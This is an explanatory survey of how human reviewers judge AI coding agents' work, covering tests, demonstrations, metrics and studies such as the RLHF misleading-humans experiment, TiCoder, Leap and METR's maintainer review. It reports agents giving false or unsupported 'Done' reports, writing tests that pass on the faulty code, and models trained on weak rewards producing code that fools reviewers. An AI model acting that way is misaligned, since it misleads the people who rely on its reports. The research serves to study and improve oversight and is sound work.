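# Making AI agents' work reviewable: test results, demonstrations and metrics as evidence for human reviewers

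## What a reviewer has to judge and what can help

AI agents are systems built on language models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. People now give them jobs that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as repairing software, hunting for security flaws, drafting research papers and finding answers on the web. A person usually has to decide whether to accept the finished work. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that line-by-line reading cannot keep pace with the volume of code that agents produce, so people will have to inspect evidence about the code instead. Their decisions would then depend heavily on the quality of that evidence.

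*Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of a program that prints dates wrongly for some users because its date-formatting routine ignores their locale, the regional setting that makes 3 April read 3/4 in London and 4/3 in New York. A coding agent edits the routine, then writes and runs a test that checks only that the output is a string of text. The faulty routine also returned a string, so it would have passed the same test. If the agent submits the change with the message "all tests pass", the message is true but gives the reviewer no evidence that the routine now follows the user's locale.

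The reviewer has to judge whether the change does what the user asked for, whether it breaks anything that worked before, and whether the project's maintainers can look after the code afterwards. Researchers have standard tests for the first two. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grades coding agents with two sets of tests that the agents never see. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass on a correct new version, so they check the requested behaviour. Pass-to-pass tests pass on both versions, so they catch damage to existing behaviour.

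Maintainability is harder to test. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) lists readability and readiness for production among the qualities its test-based benchmark leaves out. Length is part of the problem. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real software issues, are consistently longer than the reference patches, so people have more code to read and later maintain.

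Even a project's own test can miss both of the first two problems. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced a case in Django, a widely used web framework. Users had reported that calling flush() on an output object, which should push waiting text out immediately, had no effect. A Qwen model added a flush inside the write() method but did not fix flush() itself. The patch passed because the official test writes some text, calls flush(), writes again, and then checks only that a flush happened at some point. The patch also crashed on output objects that can write but cannot flush, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral, fixed the fault properly and got the same test result.

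### Kinds of review material

The finished artefact is the work product without evidence of how the agent made it or how it behaves. Review material is anything that arrives with the artefact to help a person judge it. In software, the two usually arrive together in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project. A maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes, reviews the pull request before merging it.

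| Material | What it is | What it can help to settle | Who usually produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | A line-by-line listing of what a change adds and removes | What changed, and whether people could maintain it | Version-control software, from the agent's edits |
| Test result | Pass or fail from a test suite, a set of automated checks that run the software | Whether the software does what the tests' author expected, on the inputs tried | The project's developers, the agent or an outsider writes the tests; a machine runs them |
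| Demonstration | A showing of the software in use: live, or as a recording, screenshots or a document of commands and outputs | Whether the feature works in the case shown | The agent, as a rule, which also picks the case |
| Summary metric | One number that stands for many results, such as a pass rate or a speed-up | How well the work does overall, if the measurement is sound | The agent's own script, or an outside benchmark |
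| Trace | The record of the steps an agent took | How the agent got there, and whether it did what it reports | The software around the agent, sometimes in an abridged form |
| Reproducible test case | An input and instructions with which anyone can make the reported behaviour happen again | Whether the reported behaviour is real | The agent or another reporter writes it; the reviewer runs it |

The diff is the evidence closest to the artefact. For a code change, it is the change itself, but it doesn't show the program running. Test results show some of the program's behaviour. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a reviewer who has passing tests and a compact diff but still may not know whether a second run would give the same result, whether the tests exercised the relevant behaviour, or whether the riskiest decisions appear anywhere in the material.

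The most helpful material depends on the work and the reviewer. Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest, for instance, a short file on how a data-processing program handles missing values or, for a web page, a picture. They also note that experienced developers tend to inspect the code, while beginners rely more on explanations and things they can see working.

The agent's closing message does not belong in the table, because it is a claim that the other material has to support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports, from real sessions between developers and agents, with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Most of these claims were not outright inventions. In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result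 and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, and the pull request that the user cared about had not changed. In another, an agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check had examined the previous version. The tests and the health check were real, but they did not support the agents' claims, and someone who read only the message could not have noticed.

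### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and the cost of checking

A reviewer can approve incorrect work (false acceptance) or reject correct work (false rejection). Rejecting everything avoids the first error and approving everything avoids the second, so the rate of one means little without the rate of the other.

Cuadron and Gupta encountered this problem when they asked ten AI models to review finished code. Each model judged 2,180 implementations, half of them wrong. The seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations, while the three strict models rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. At least in this form, having a second model review the code mostly changes which kind of error occurs.

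The harm from a false acceptance depends on what people build on top of it. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on the same project, each starting from the code the previous one had left. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from clean code, and the agents seldom went back to repair earlier mistakes. False rejections did less harm in this setting. Rejecting one in ten correct submissions at random lowered the share of completed chains by at most 2 percentage points, but rejecting half of them erased most of the gain from outside checking.

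Extra evidence can also cause false rejections. Sion and April let the results of an independent verifier decide whether a program could be released. The fullest version of the verifier blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 runs, partly because their own test software could not run one common style of test. With that corrected, the verifier still blocked correct programs in 8 of the 15 runs.

Checking also takes time. Yang and colleagues followed 286 cases in which a user challenged an agent's report. Resolving each one took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity (the median was 5.57 minutes, so a few long disputes pull the average up). Those minutes exclude the time the user spent reading and thinking, which is probably scarcer than agent time.

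Wang, Yang and colleagues put the reviewer's side of this into a formula. A user *H* gives a task to an agent *C* and has a specification z_H in mind, meaning what the user actually wants. The agent delivers an output *o*, which includes any review material. The user examines it and reaches a judgement s_H. The true verdict is y\*. Verifiability is then the expected agreement between the two:

V(H, C) = E[ A( s_H, y\*(o, z_H) ) ]

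Here E is the average over tasks and outputs, and A is some measure of agreement, such as accuracy. With plain accuracy, V equals one minus the share of reviews that end in a false acceptance or a false rejection. V measures how well reviewers judge the work, not how good the work is, so a bad change with obvious faults counts in the agent's favour. If 60% of an agent's changes are correct, a reviewer who approves everything unread still scores 0.6. Accuracy also treats the two errors as equally bad, which they rarely are, and the formula leaves out the reviewer's time. Wang, Yang and colleagues ask how much material people can take in before their judgement suffers, but leave the question open.

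### Independent evidence

They object to relying on tests because developers now rarely write a test suite before they ask an agent for code, so the same agent tends to write both. They argue that such tests are not independent evidence. The user has to check whether the tests capture the intention as well as whether the code does, which shifts the effort without reducing it. They still see value in tests that state a requirement once and spare people from checking it again.

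An independent check here means one that the agent being judged did not write and could not alter. Sion and April distinguish three ways an agent's own tests can mislead reviewers who lack such a check. The agent may work until its tests pass but miss their purpose. It may misread the request, so that the code passes the tests even though both are wrong. Or it may understand the request but test only the part it thought of.

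Their experiment found the last of these. An agent built three small services, correctly in every run, and wrote tests for them. The experimenters checked those tests against 46 deliberate faults, and the tests caught 85.1% of them on average. A second instance of the same model started fresh from the specification and saw the code only after writing its first tests. Its tests caught 95.4%. Tests by a verifier from a different company caught 85.1%, the same as the builder's. That comparison involves only one pair of models and cannot separate the effect of the vendor from that of the model's ability, but it suggests that a fresh start matters more than a different vendor.

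Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of this shared misreading in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five language models write programs, kept only the faulty ones, and then had the models write tests. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the model had written the faulty code first. Both figures are low partly because the researchers deliberately kept the faults that were hardest to expose.

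Tests based on a specification can also miss problems that the specification doesn't cover. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rebuilt existing utilities from their manuals, including programs on the scale of make, which builds software from its source files. The rebuilt make passed all the tests that the agents had generated, but at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers learned much more from trying it on real software than from running further tests based on the same specification.

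Running a repair's test on the old code is a fairly easy way to expose an empty test. Xu and Wu did this systematically, replaying agents' checks on the original faulty version and on the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks that they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code, so they did not show whether the agent had repaired the fault. In 23.8% of runs without any prompting about evidence, the agent submitted a patch with no passing checks except ones of this kind. A test that fails before the repair and passes after it is better evidence, though the Django test did this and the patch was still wrong.

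### How much a passing test should move a reviewer

Bayes' rule makes the effect of independence concrete. It gives the probability that a change is correct after a pass:

P(correct | pass) = P(pass | correct) × P(correct) / P(pass)

Passing tests are weaker evidence that a change is correct when the agent wrote the tests to fit its code. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 60 of every 100 changes from an agent are correct, and that 95% of those, or 57, pass the tests. If somebody else wrote the tests and only 30% of wrong changes pass, then 12 of the 40 wrong changes pass, and the probability that a passing change is correct is 57/69, or about 83%. If the agent wrote the tests to fit its code and 80% of wrong changes pass, then 32 wrong changes pass, and the probability is 57/89, or about 64%, which is only slightly above the 60% the reviewer started with.

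The difference arises because correct changes pass about 3.2 times as often as wrong ones in the first case and about 1.2 times as often in the second. The number of tests has no direct effect. If all 225 tests in a suite are based on the same misreading, passing all of them provides little more evidence than passing one.

Measured ratios can be worse than the invented pessimistic one. In *FeatureArc*, ten agents extended software features in stages with no outside feedback, and 50.4% of all stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour. The figure was 52.7% for stages where the agent's own last test had passed and 45.2% where it had failed. Since the agent's last test passed in 73.8% of stages, these figures imply that it passed in about 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.1. For the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, the hidden tests passed in 68.6% of stages where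 its own last test had passed and 68.1% where it had failed, so that result was almost no help in telling correct stages from wrong ones. This was a hard setting because the agents were often building on earlier mistakes that they had not noticed.

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) found somewhat more signal, depending on which tests the agent ran. Across 893 runs of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, the patch was right 72% of the time when the first passing test came from the file or module that held the relevant hidden tests. It was right 60% of the time when the agent had run only a script of its own, though only 5% of runs were in that group. A reviewer who reads "all tests pass" would therefore benefit from asking who wrote the tests and whether they fail on the old code.

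The cases start with people judging small programs under time pressure. They then cover patches, demonstrations, speed-up figures, security reports, research manuscripts and a web agent's step-by-step records, and end with the everyday review of agents' pull requests on GitHub.

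## Timed reviewers judging programs: code alone, with tests, and with running values

Before AI agents could repair whole software projects, three experiments tested how well people judge much smaller pieces of AI-written code when given different kinds of help. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), reviewers could write and run their own tests. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) introduced TiCoder, which proposes tests for the user to confirm or reject. *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Leap, an editor that shows running values (the contents of a program's variables as it runs) beside the code. The language models in all three are long out of date, but the findings about reviewers have probably aged better.

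| Study | People | What they judged | Help besides the code | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdowsi and colleagues (Leap) | 17, in two groups | Five AI suggestions for each of two set tasks | Running values for one group, a Run button for the other | 10 minutes a task |
| Fakhoury and colleagues (TiCoder) | 15, who each used three assistants | Five AI suggestions for each of three tasks | None, or two proposed tests | 15 minutes a task |
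| Wen and colleagues | 10 students | One program at a time, on 250 problems | Tests that they wrote themselves | 10 minutes a program |

### Reviewers who wrote their own tests

Wen and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models, makes the models' mistakes harder for people to notice. In RLHF, people rate a sample of the model's outputs. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, because paying people to rate every output would cost too much. They use its predictions to adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. Raters in a hurry may approve work that only looks right. If looking right is easier to achieve than being right, the training can make answers look better without correcting their errors.

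The programs were attempts at programming puzzles from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 tests per puzzle. In one puzzle, a cinema clerk who starts with no change sells 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people who each hold a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the program must determine whether the clerk can serve everyone. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its puzzle. The model was Deepseek-Coder-7B, which has 7 billion parameters and was small even then.

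Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how reviewers behaved in a pilot study. Those reviewers often judged a program by trying it on simple inputs, with an average of 2.4 tests per program. During training, a program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. Passing these tests correlated with reviewers' actual verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63) and more closely than real correctness did (0.49).

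The reviewers were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired 20 and dropped those who cheated or worked carelessly in a trial round. Each reviewer saw a problem and one program, had ten minutes to write tests and run the program, then stated how confident they were that it was correct. Reviewers earned $9 for a fully confident verdict that was right and $1 for one that was wrong. They did not know whether a program came from the model before or after RLHF, and the interface blocked copying to stop them pasting the code into ChatGPT.

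After RLHF, reviewers approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the share of correct programs barely rose. The reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, so verifiability, measured by plain accuracy, fell from about 0.69 to 0.54, where tossing a coin would score 0.5. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

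Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so less effort does not explain the change. Nine of the ten reviewers did worse on these programs, although with so few people the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

The reviewers' explanations suggest why they accepted wrong programs. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed a reviewer's first test. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a reviewer's tests. One reviewer was fully convinced by a program that passed four tests but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The model had never seen the reviewers' tests, so training on two easy tests per problem had apparently been enough to produce programs that handle easy inputs in general.

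The programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions (short named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled branching. In one pair of wrong programs, the one written before RLHF passed 58.1% of the APPS tests and the one written after passed 32.6%. Reviewers caught the error in the first program, a condition it ignored, because the code was clearly structured. They could not follow the second program, so they wrote three tests, and it passed all of them.

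Some easily spotted mistakes also disappeared. In the cinema puzzle, reviewers rejected the earlier program after noticing that it looked up the notes of previous customers without checking that there were any. The later program was also wrong, but it didn't have that mistake, and it passed five of the reviewers' tests.

The weakness of the reward seems to matter more than the training itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only for passing all the APPS tests, correctness improved and false acceptance rose much less than with the weaker reward. They measured this on a subset of 160 problems.

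The reviewers' independent tests failed as checks because they resembled the tests used in training. Checks that are easy to anticipate do not protect a reviewer, even when they are independent of the author.

In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, a 2026 survey of 116 people, 73.3% said they check AI-written code by running it and looking at the output, 26.7% said they use unit tests (tests of single functions), and 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Respondents who read more carefully reported such bugs less often (a rank correlation of −0.53), but the data are self-reported and can't establish that careful reading made the difference.

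### How far the RLHF result holds

The experiment has limits. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote short puzzle solutions, two easy tests stood in for human approval, and the reviewers were students. Maintainers who know their project might look for quite different faults.

A more serious objection concerns the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut off much of the input the model needed. The worst problems were in a companion experiment in which the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers. False acceptance had risen by about 24 points in that experiment. By the critics' estimate, the model received too little of the story to work out the answer in about 88% of cases, and the reward model received none of it. Training under those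 conditions can hardly teach a model to answer correctly, so it can only make the model's arguments more persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues repaired one version of the story experiment by supplying the full stories, switching to a newer model and changing the prompts. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original. They did not repeat the part with human reviewers, so they did not measure whether false acceptance would still rise.

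The programming experiment had milder versions of these faults. Training cut off roughly a third of the problem statements and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have favoured dense code, but Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the programming result. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately used flawed supervision, and that cutting off long inputs is common in training software.

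The critique makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would have an effect this large. It probably weakens the readability finding most, because the length limit could also explain that result. Whatever produced the wrong programs, experienced students with ten minutes, a working interpreter and money at stake still accepted nearly half of them.

### TiCoder: tests that the user confirms

Wen and colleagues' reviewers had to guess which inputs might expose a fault. TiCoder finds promising inputs by comparing several versions of the program:

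1. The user describes a function in words.
2. A language model writes a set of candidate programs and a set of tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output.
3. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and shows the user the test that best divides them.
4. The user says whether the test should pass or fail, or that the function has no defined result for that input.
5. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer. It then asks about another test or returns the remaining candidates with the tests that the user approved.

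Suppose the user wants a function that accepts two runs of lower-case letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to decide whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that accepts that string. The user has also clarified a point the original description may have left open.

TiCoder ranks the tests with a simple score:

s(t) = min(P, F) / max(P, F)

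P is the number of candidates that pass test *t*, and F is the number that fail it. If six candidates split three to three, the score is 1, and either answer removes half of them. A five-to-one split scores 0.2. If all six pass or all six fail, the score is 0 because the test doesn't separate them.

The score also misses misreadings that all the candidates share. The candidates behave the same way on an input that would expose such a misreading, so the test with that input scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the ranking. Konstantinou and colleagues warn that shared misreadings are a particular danger when the description is ambiguous.

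Fakhoury and colleagues tried the idea on 15 people. *Intent Formalization* (2026), which reviews work on turning people's wishes into checkable statements, describes them as professional developers, but the original paper lists at least nine as academics. Each person did three short tasks, each with a different assistant. For every task, GPT-3.5 had written four faulty candidates, and the researchers added one correct program. Assistant 1 showed all five candidates at once. Assistant 2 first showed two tests and asked whether each should pass. Assistant 3 showed only the inputs of those tests and asked for the right outputs. Participants then had to identify the correct candidate, if there was one, and could copy the code and run it.

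| Average result | Assistant 1: candidates only | Assistant 2: user confirms or rejects tests | Assistant 3: user supplies the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of judgement (0 to 1) | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Self-reported cognitive load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

Only Assistant 2's gain in correctness was statistically significant. Both assistants with tests significantly reduced cognitive load, the mental effort and strain that participants reported. The differences in time could easily be due to chance, but the extra questions did not noticeably slow people down.

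The tests helped participants partly by giving them concrete examples to think about. In a task about multiplying "increasing contiguous" numbers, people without tests struggled to say what confused them until they had made up an example, while people who saw tests could point to one already there.

Supplying an output was harder than confirming one. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer of 0 confirmed it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. In TiCoder, a mistake like this removes the correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a question.

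They also point out that the proposed answer happened to be right, and that people might not have caught a wrong one. There is a little evidence that people would have, because everyone using Assistant 2 in the underscore task rejected both proposed tests, which had wrong outputs. But these were only two tests on one small function.

The comparison between the assistants also favours TiCoder in two ways. The researchers made sure the tests caught one or two of the faulty candidates, which a live system cannot guarantee. People who answered correctly then chose among three or four candidates, while users of Assistant 1 chose among five, so even a guess was more likely to be right. The study therefore measures the combined effect of well-chosen tests and a shorter list.

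A larger simulation shows roughly how much filtering and ranking can help without any change in human judgement. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, GPT-4-32k's answer was correct 67.1% of the time. After a simulated user who never makes mistakes answered one question, TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct 81.6% of the time. Fakhoury and colleagues treat such figures as an upper limit because real users make mistakes.

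Someone reviewing an agent's finished work usually has only one version of it. TiCoder's method needs several versions to compare, so somebody would also have to produce alternatives, and running many versions of a large program takes far more computation than running many versions of one function.

### Leap: running values beside the code

Ferdowsi and colleagues showed reviewers the program's running values instead of tests. They started from the idea that people skip running AI-written code because it takes effort to decide which values to look at, add commands to print them, run the program and match the output to the right lines. Their tool, Leap, removes these steps. The user asks for code, gets five suggestions and previews one in the editor, where boxes beside the lines immediately show the values at each point and update with every edit.

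Of the 17 participants, 15 were students and two were professional engineers. Eight used Leap with the boxes. The other nine used the same editor with a Run button and an output panel, so they could see the same values if they made the effort. Everyone did two tasks with fixed suggestions:

- In the letter-pair task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of neighbouring letters in a string and settle ties alphabetically. All five suggestions were wrong.
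- In the data task, it had to compute statistics from a table about dogs, using the data-analysis library pandas. Two of the five suggestions were right.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of failure: over-reliance, or submitting a wrong solution without noticing the error, and under-reliance, or running out of time before working out whether the suggestions were right. If someone found the fault but ran out of time while fixing it, the researchers counted that as judging the code successfully.

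All six failures were in the group without running values. Three were cases of over-reliance in the letter-pair task, and three were cases of under-reliance in the data task. One participant accounted for two of the six failures. The pattern is suggestive, but the numbers are very small. In each task, chance alone would produce a three-to-none split between the groups about one time in five (p = 0.206). Ferdowsi and colleagues conclude that running values lead to more accurate judgements, which is a stronger claim than these figures support.

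The recordings show more about why people failed. All three who over-relied had missed that the suggestion they chose did not settle ties alphabetically. One never ran the code, and the other two tried only one suggestion. One of them had trusted a comment in the code that incorrectly described ties as resolved alphabetically. In the data task, people without the boxes lost time adding print commands and rerunning the code, and one forgot which suggestions had looked promising.

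Five of the eight people with running values noticed the tie problem because they could see two letter pairs with the same count. Only one person in the other group found it from intermediate values. However, the input supplied in the study contained a tie. On a string with a single most frequent pair, the running values would have shown only a correct calculation. Running values make it easier to see what happens on a given input, but someone still has to choose an input that exposes the fault.

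The boxes reduced effort only in the data task, where participants who had them reported lower load on four of five measures and spent a median of 14% of their time reading suggestions, against 30% for the other group. In the letter-pair task, neither reading time nor load differed significantly. Participants explained that in the data task they learned little from reading code full of unfamiliar library commands. In the letter-pair task they also cared about how the code was written, and running values don't help much in judging maintainability.

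Other research on inspecting values by eye is mixed. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which inspecting data this way was a successful check and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results. Inspection is also difficult because even a short program can produce a long list of values. *SPARK* (2026), a classroom tool, addresses this by grouping the values from many students' programs so that an instructor can scan them together. Reviewers reading the trace of a long agent run face the same problem on a larger scale.

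### When people can judge a test

The three experiments suggest that the choice of input matters more than the number of tests. In TiCoder, the tests covered cases where plausible programs gave different outputs, and the user had to say what the program should do. Wen and colleagues' reviewers also had to decide what the right output was, but they chose a few simple inputs, which the wrong programs handled well. In Leap, people without tests of their own could find a fault because the supplied input happened to trigger it.

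This comparison cannot show how much each factor contributes, because the experiments used different tasks, models and measures of success. None of them gave the same programs to two groups, one with simple tests and the other with revealing ones.

TiCoder's approach also depends on people being able to tell good tests from bad ones. A newer and larger experiment casts doubt on that. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. These assertions described what a function's output must look like for any valid input. The functions were correct, but half of the assertions were wrong.

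Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so they were only about 1.4 times as likely to approve a correct assertion as an incorrect one. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Experience with programming, Python or assertions made no detectable difference.

The widest gap came from a function that returns the distinct elements two lists have in common. The incorrect assertion looked plausible but mishandled repeated elements. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], while the assertion requires [1, 1]. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one recognised the error.

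The result seems to conflict with TiCoder's, but the two groups judged different things. TiCoder's users saw one input and its output at a time and only had to decide whether the pair matched what they wanted. Kaufman and colleagues' participants had to check a general rule, which meant searching for a case that would break it. Ten more programmers did the task while thinking aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion to be wrong, they worked through a failing example, mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. This suggests that reviewers will often find a concrete example easier to judge than a general statement, though an example covers only one case.

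People in a hurry may also miss more faults. Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97. However, the study did not vary the time available, and harder assertions could have affected both averages.

Kaufman and colleagues added plain-language comments to some assertions and found that even accurate comments did not significantly improve judgement. Comments that left out part of what the assertion checked were worse than accurate ones, and made people more confident than no comment did (4.25 out of 5 against 3.99). An agent's summary of its own tests may have the same effect if it is accurate but incomplete.

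People may also examine a test less closely when they did not write it. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), several students felt less accountable for tests that ChatGPT had written and were more willing to accept them uncritically. TiCoder requires users to decide about each test, but they can still click through its questions without thinking.

*Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026) describes a planned experiment that gives people more control. Participants will ask for a test suite, then have individual tests explained, rewritten or deleted, and only then ask for the function. One planned measure is whether the function passes every test in the resulting suite, so a participant who keeps a wrong test could score well with a wrong function.

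## Patches that pass the tests, reviewed by the projects' maintainers

The programs in those experiments were short, and nobody had to maintain them. A software project may keep the code it accepts for years, so its maintainers care about more than whether a patch works today. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed tests from their projects. The maintainers accepted roughly four in ten of them, compared with about seven in ten patches by human developers.

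### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The patches were attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues that AI companies long used to compare their coding models. Its makers collected the issues from twelve popular open-source Python projects, along with the pull request that resolved each one. As Brand and Denain explain in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), the model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. It sees neither the human fix nor the tests that came with it. An automated grader then applies the model's patch and runs fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, counting the patch as correct only if every test passes. The grader is therefore an independent check, since the agent cannot tailor its patch to the hidden tests.

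Annotators estimated that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour each. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, Django.

The grader runs only the test files that the human developers changed in their fix, so it leaves some behaviour untested. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran each project's full test suite on the passing patches of three AI tools. On average, 7.8% failed. To find wrong patches that pass every existing test, the researchers had a language model write new tests that pass with the human fix and fail with the AI patch, or the reverse. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not necessarily an error, because an issue can often be solved in several ways. The researchers inspected 77 of these patches and judged 28.6% of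 them certainly incorrect, from which they estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was switched off. In that mode, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number returned something that Python treats as true, even when the imaginary part was zero. The human fix tests whether the imaginary part differs from zero. The AI tool CodeStory skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error message disappeared and the official tests passed, but SymPy would now accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

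Wang, Pradel and Liu could not understand the fault from the two diffs alone and had to look up how two other functions worked. A new test made the fault obvious with one reproducible case, which was more useful to a reviewer than the whole official test result. When the test tried to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation was off, the human version raised an error and the AI version did not.

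### What the maintainers saw

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 AI patches covering 95 issues. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones.

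The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their old state. The projects' automatic checks no longer ran on such old versions, so the maintainers had no live test runs or style checks. They had each patch's diff, and METR told them only that the patches had passed an automated grader built from tests, without giving the tests' names or any output. For each patch, they accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any refusal, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable.

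METR made two choices that favoured the AI patches. It removed stray debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write them.

METR counted patches that failed the grader as rejected, without a full review. To check this shortcut, the maintainers looked at 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the grader. The check is rough because METR did not choose these patches at random.

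### Allowing for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which their projects had once merged. Reviewers differ in taste, and the same reviewer may decide differently on another day. METR therefore treated 68% as the best score that a patch-writer could expect from this panel, and divided by it:

adjusted score = share of patches accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. The grader's scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the grader.

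The maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the grader's after the adjustment and 34.9 points below without it. Together, these gaps imply that the grader passed about 58% of the AI patches and the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for noise. The averages imply a slightly lower share, a little over 40%.

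The 68% comes from only 47 patches, and METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in it. A rough calculation suggests the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. The average gap would still be about 16 points if it were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%.

The human patches also had an advantage. Developers had usually revised them in response to comments before the merge, and a maintainer might recognise a change that is now part of the project. If maintainers approved some of these patches too easily, 68% is too high as a measure of the panel's strictness and the adjusted gap is too wide. METR warns against reading the study as an equal comparison of people and AI.

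To test whether the maintainers were objecting only to final details, METR counted a patch as good enough if its reviewer judged it at least about 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard. The AI models' scores were still roughly half of their scores from the grader.

| Patches compared | Grader's score minus maintainers' score, in points (standard error) | How much faster the grader's score rose, in points a year (standard error) |
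|---|---|---|
| All, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest, adjusted | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The first column of numbers is well supported because the gap appears in every project. The second is much less certain. Over all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's, which would mean that the grader was becoming a worse guide over time. But the difference misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Without GPT-5, the one model in the sample that did not lead the field at its release, it falls to 4.1 points a year, far less than its standard error, and in scikit-learn it is reversed. METR calls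 it suggestive at most, which seems right for a trend fitted to five data points.

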